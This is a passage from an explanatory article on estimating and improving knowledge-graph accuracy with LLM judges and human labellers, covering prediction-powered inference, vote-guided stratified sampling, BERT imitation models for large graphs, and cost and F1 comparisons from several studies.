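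The Rogan–Gladen correction does have one advantage. Simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it still works when the labelled sample's accuracy differs from the graph's, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose people label only triples about famous entities, and 95% of these are true. With DeepSeek-V3's rates, basic PPI would then put DBpedia's accuracy at 92%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 85%. But the judge's rates may well differ between the sample and the graph, since judges tend to recognise more facts about famous entities. Drawing a random sample from the whole graph is safer, and it is easy when the graph is already in a database.

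Labels that people collected for another purpose, such as checking suspicious triples, are not a random sample. Most PPI methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier labels don't influence which items people label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although some newer versions allow this influence.

### Letting the votes guide the sample

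PPI uses the judge's verdicts after people have labelled a random sample. Marchesin and colleagues use the verdicts earlier, to decide which triples people should label. Their method has five steps:

1. Four models judge every triple from their own knowledge. A triple's score is the share of "true" votes, so three votes out of four give 0.75. The scores of all triples with the same subject are then averaged. If three triples about Marie Curie score 1, 0.75 and 0.5, Curie's score is 0.75.
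2. Software sorts the entities into at most ten groups by score. It makes narrower groups where many entities have similar scores, and merges groups that turn out to be too uniform.
3. The software draws a few triples from every group. After that, it keeps picking groups at random, with larger groups more likely to be picked. Within the group, it picks an entity and up to three of its triples, because checking several facts about one entity is faster than identifying a new one each time.
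4. People label these triples.
5. The software estimates the accuracy of each group from the human labels and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the graph's triples. If the margin of error is above five percentage points, it returns to step 3.

The models' votes are used to group entities and don't enter the estimate, so the models' mistakes don't carry over into the result. If the votes are poor, people have to label more triples. The method uses all the votes instead of a majority verdict because a two-two split puts an entity in a different group from one with a unanimous vote.

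Marchesin and colleagues left out retrieved documents partly because, with them included, the scores might reflect how easy it was to find pages about an entity rather than how accurate its triples were.

The method helps because a group in which nearly all the triples are true, or nearly all are false, needs only a few checks. The table shows how many triples people had to label on average over 1,000 simulated runs:

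| Test set | No groups | Groups by number of triples per entity | Best single model | Four models' votes | Ideal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | 116 | 106 | 78 | 54 | 42 |
| DBpedia | 224 | 218 | 203 | 195 | 46 |
| FactBench | 252 | 231 | 205 | 200 | 102 |

The ideal groups are based on each entity's true accuracy, which nobody knows in a real evaluation, so they only show how much better the groups could be. The votes achieved more than 80% of the possible saving on NELL but only 16% on DBpedia, where the four models together were not significantly better than most of the individual models. The groups explained 6% of the variation in accuracy between entities on DBpedia, compared with 35% on NELL.

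The number of labels also varies a lot between runs. On NELL, it averages 54 with a standard deviation of 40, so a single evaluation could easily take twice as long as expected.

Marchesin and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, but it averaged 0.87 on DBpedia, where the true value is 0.85, and 0.92 on NELL, where it is 0.91. Chance can't explain a two-point difference over 1,000 runs. The stopping rule probably causes the bias. A sample with very few errors has a narrower margin of error, so sampling is more likely to stop when the sample happens to overstate the graph's accuracy. A two-point difference is well within the five-point margin, but it would matter to someone comparing two versions of a graph.

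### What the votes save

These are the total costs, assuming that three experts check each triple for $5.71 each:

| Test set | Without votes | With votes | Of which LLMs | Working time saved per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | $1,987 | $926 | $1 | 47 minutes |
| DBpedia | $3,837 | $3,347 | $7 | 20 minutes |
| FactBench | $4,317 | $3,429 | $3 | 35 minutes |

The models cost almost nothing, but the time they save is modest, because people can estimate the accuracy of any of these graphs without them in less than three hours. The method would be more valuable to someone who repeats the evaluation every month or wants a separate estimate for each of many predicates.

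On a large graph, using model judges can cost more than it saves, because the models have to judge every triple while people still check only a few hundred. Marchesin and colleagues tested the large-graph case on three versions of YAGO, each with about 20 million triples and artificial errors. The four models cost $34 for 50,000 triples, so judging all 20 million would cost about $14,000, which is two to three times the cost of all the human labels needed without the models' votes.

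The researchers therefore trained small models to imitate the large ones. The four LLMs judged 50,000 random triples, or 0.25% of the graph. For each LLM, the researchers trained a copy of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict that LLM's verdicts. The four BERT models then judged all 20 million triples on the researchers' own computers, and the rest of the method stayed the same.

| Accuracy of the YAGO version | No groups | Small models' votes | Ideal groups | Total cost without votes | Total cost with votes |
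|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 279 | 256 | 117 | $4,779 | $4,419 |
| 50% | 388 | 350 | 176 | $6,646 | $6,030 |
| 25% | 293 | 250 | 119 | $5,019 | $4,317 |

The votes reduced the number of human labels by 8% to 15%, even though the small models would have been misleading as direct judges. The model that imitated DeepSeek-V3 estimated the accuracy of the best version at 27% instead of 75%. The errors in the graph were artificial, so the saving could be smaller on a large graph with natural errors.

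### Using people to improve the graph

People can also spend their time correcting a graph instead of measuring its accuracy. Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, tested ways to divide the correction work between people and LLMs. Their example was the Computer Science Knowledge Graph, which contains 41 million statements that software extracted from 6.7 million papers. A typical triple is (support vector machine, outperforms, decision tree), which is a paper's claim and may not be true in general.

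The graph already had two automatic filters. One was a classifier that judged triples found in only a few papers, and the other removed triples whose subject or object had the wrong type for the relation. Of the triples the classifier judged, 34% of those it removed were correct and 35% of those it kept were wrong.

The researchers tested nine set-ups on 3,600 triples that three senior computer scientists had labelled. Precision and recall here refer to the triples that each set-up keeps. Five of the results show the main pattern:

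| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing filters | 75% | 79% | 77% | 0 |
| GPT-4o alone, without the filters | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Existing filters, then GPT-4o | 87% | 62% | 72% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet decides on the triples found in few papers | 74% | 87% | 80% | 0 |
| The same, but people decide when Claude and the classifier disagree | 78% | 86% | 82% | 444 |

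Adding GPT-4o after the filters raised precision by 12 percentage points but lowered F1 by five. By these figures, GPT-4o removed roughly 290 false triples and about as many correct ones. That might be acceptable for a medical graph, where a false statement can do harm, but not for a graph meant to cover a whole field of research.

Combining Claude with human checks raised F1 by five points over the existing filters. Tsaneva and colleagues consider this the best balance between quality and effort, but Claude alone had already raised F1 by three points.

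The test also favoured people, because the researchers simulated a human check by picking one of the three experts' labels at random, and the correct answer was defined as the majority of those same three labels. They therefore ran a second test on 600 of the triples with four PhD researchers who had not worked on the graph. The existing filters had an F1 of 75% on this set. Adding Claude raised it to 79%, whether or not people settled the disagreements. With GPT-4o, F1 was 77% both with and without human checks, and with Llama 3.3, human checks raised it by one point.

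The second test suggests that the benefit of adding people depends heavily on who they are. It does not show that people are no use here, because the PhD researchers were less experienced than the original experts and the set was small. Many of the triples are also vague and therefore hard to label, such as (information integration, acquires, patient address).

Correcting a graph also takes far more human work than measuring its accuracy. In the larger test, people checked about 12% of the triples. At that rate, they would have to check about five million triples to correct the whole graph, while a random sample of a few hundred would be enough to estimate its accuracy.
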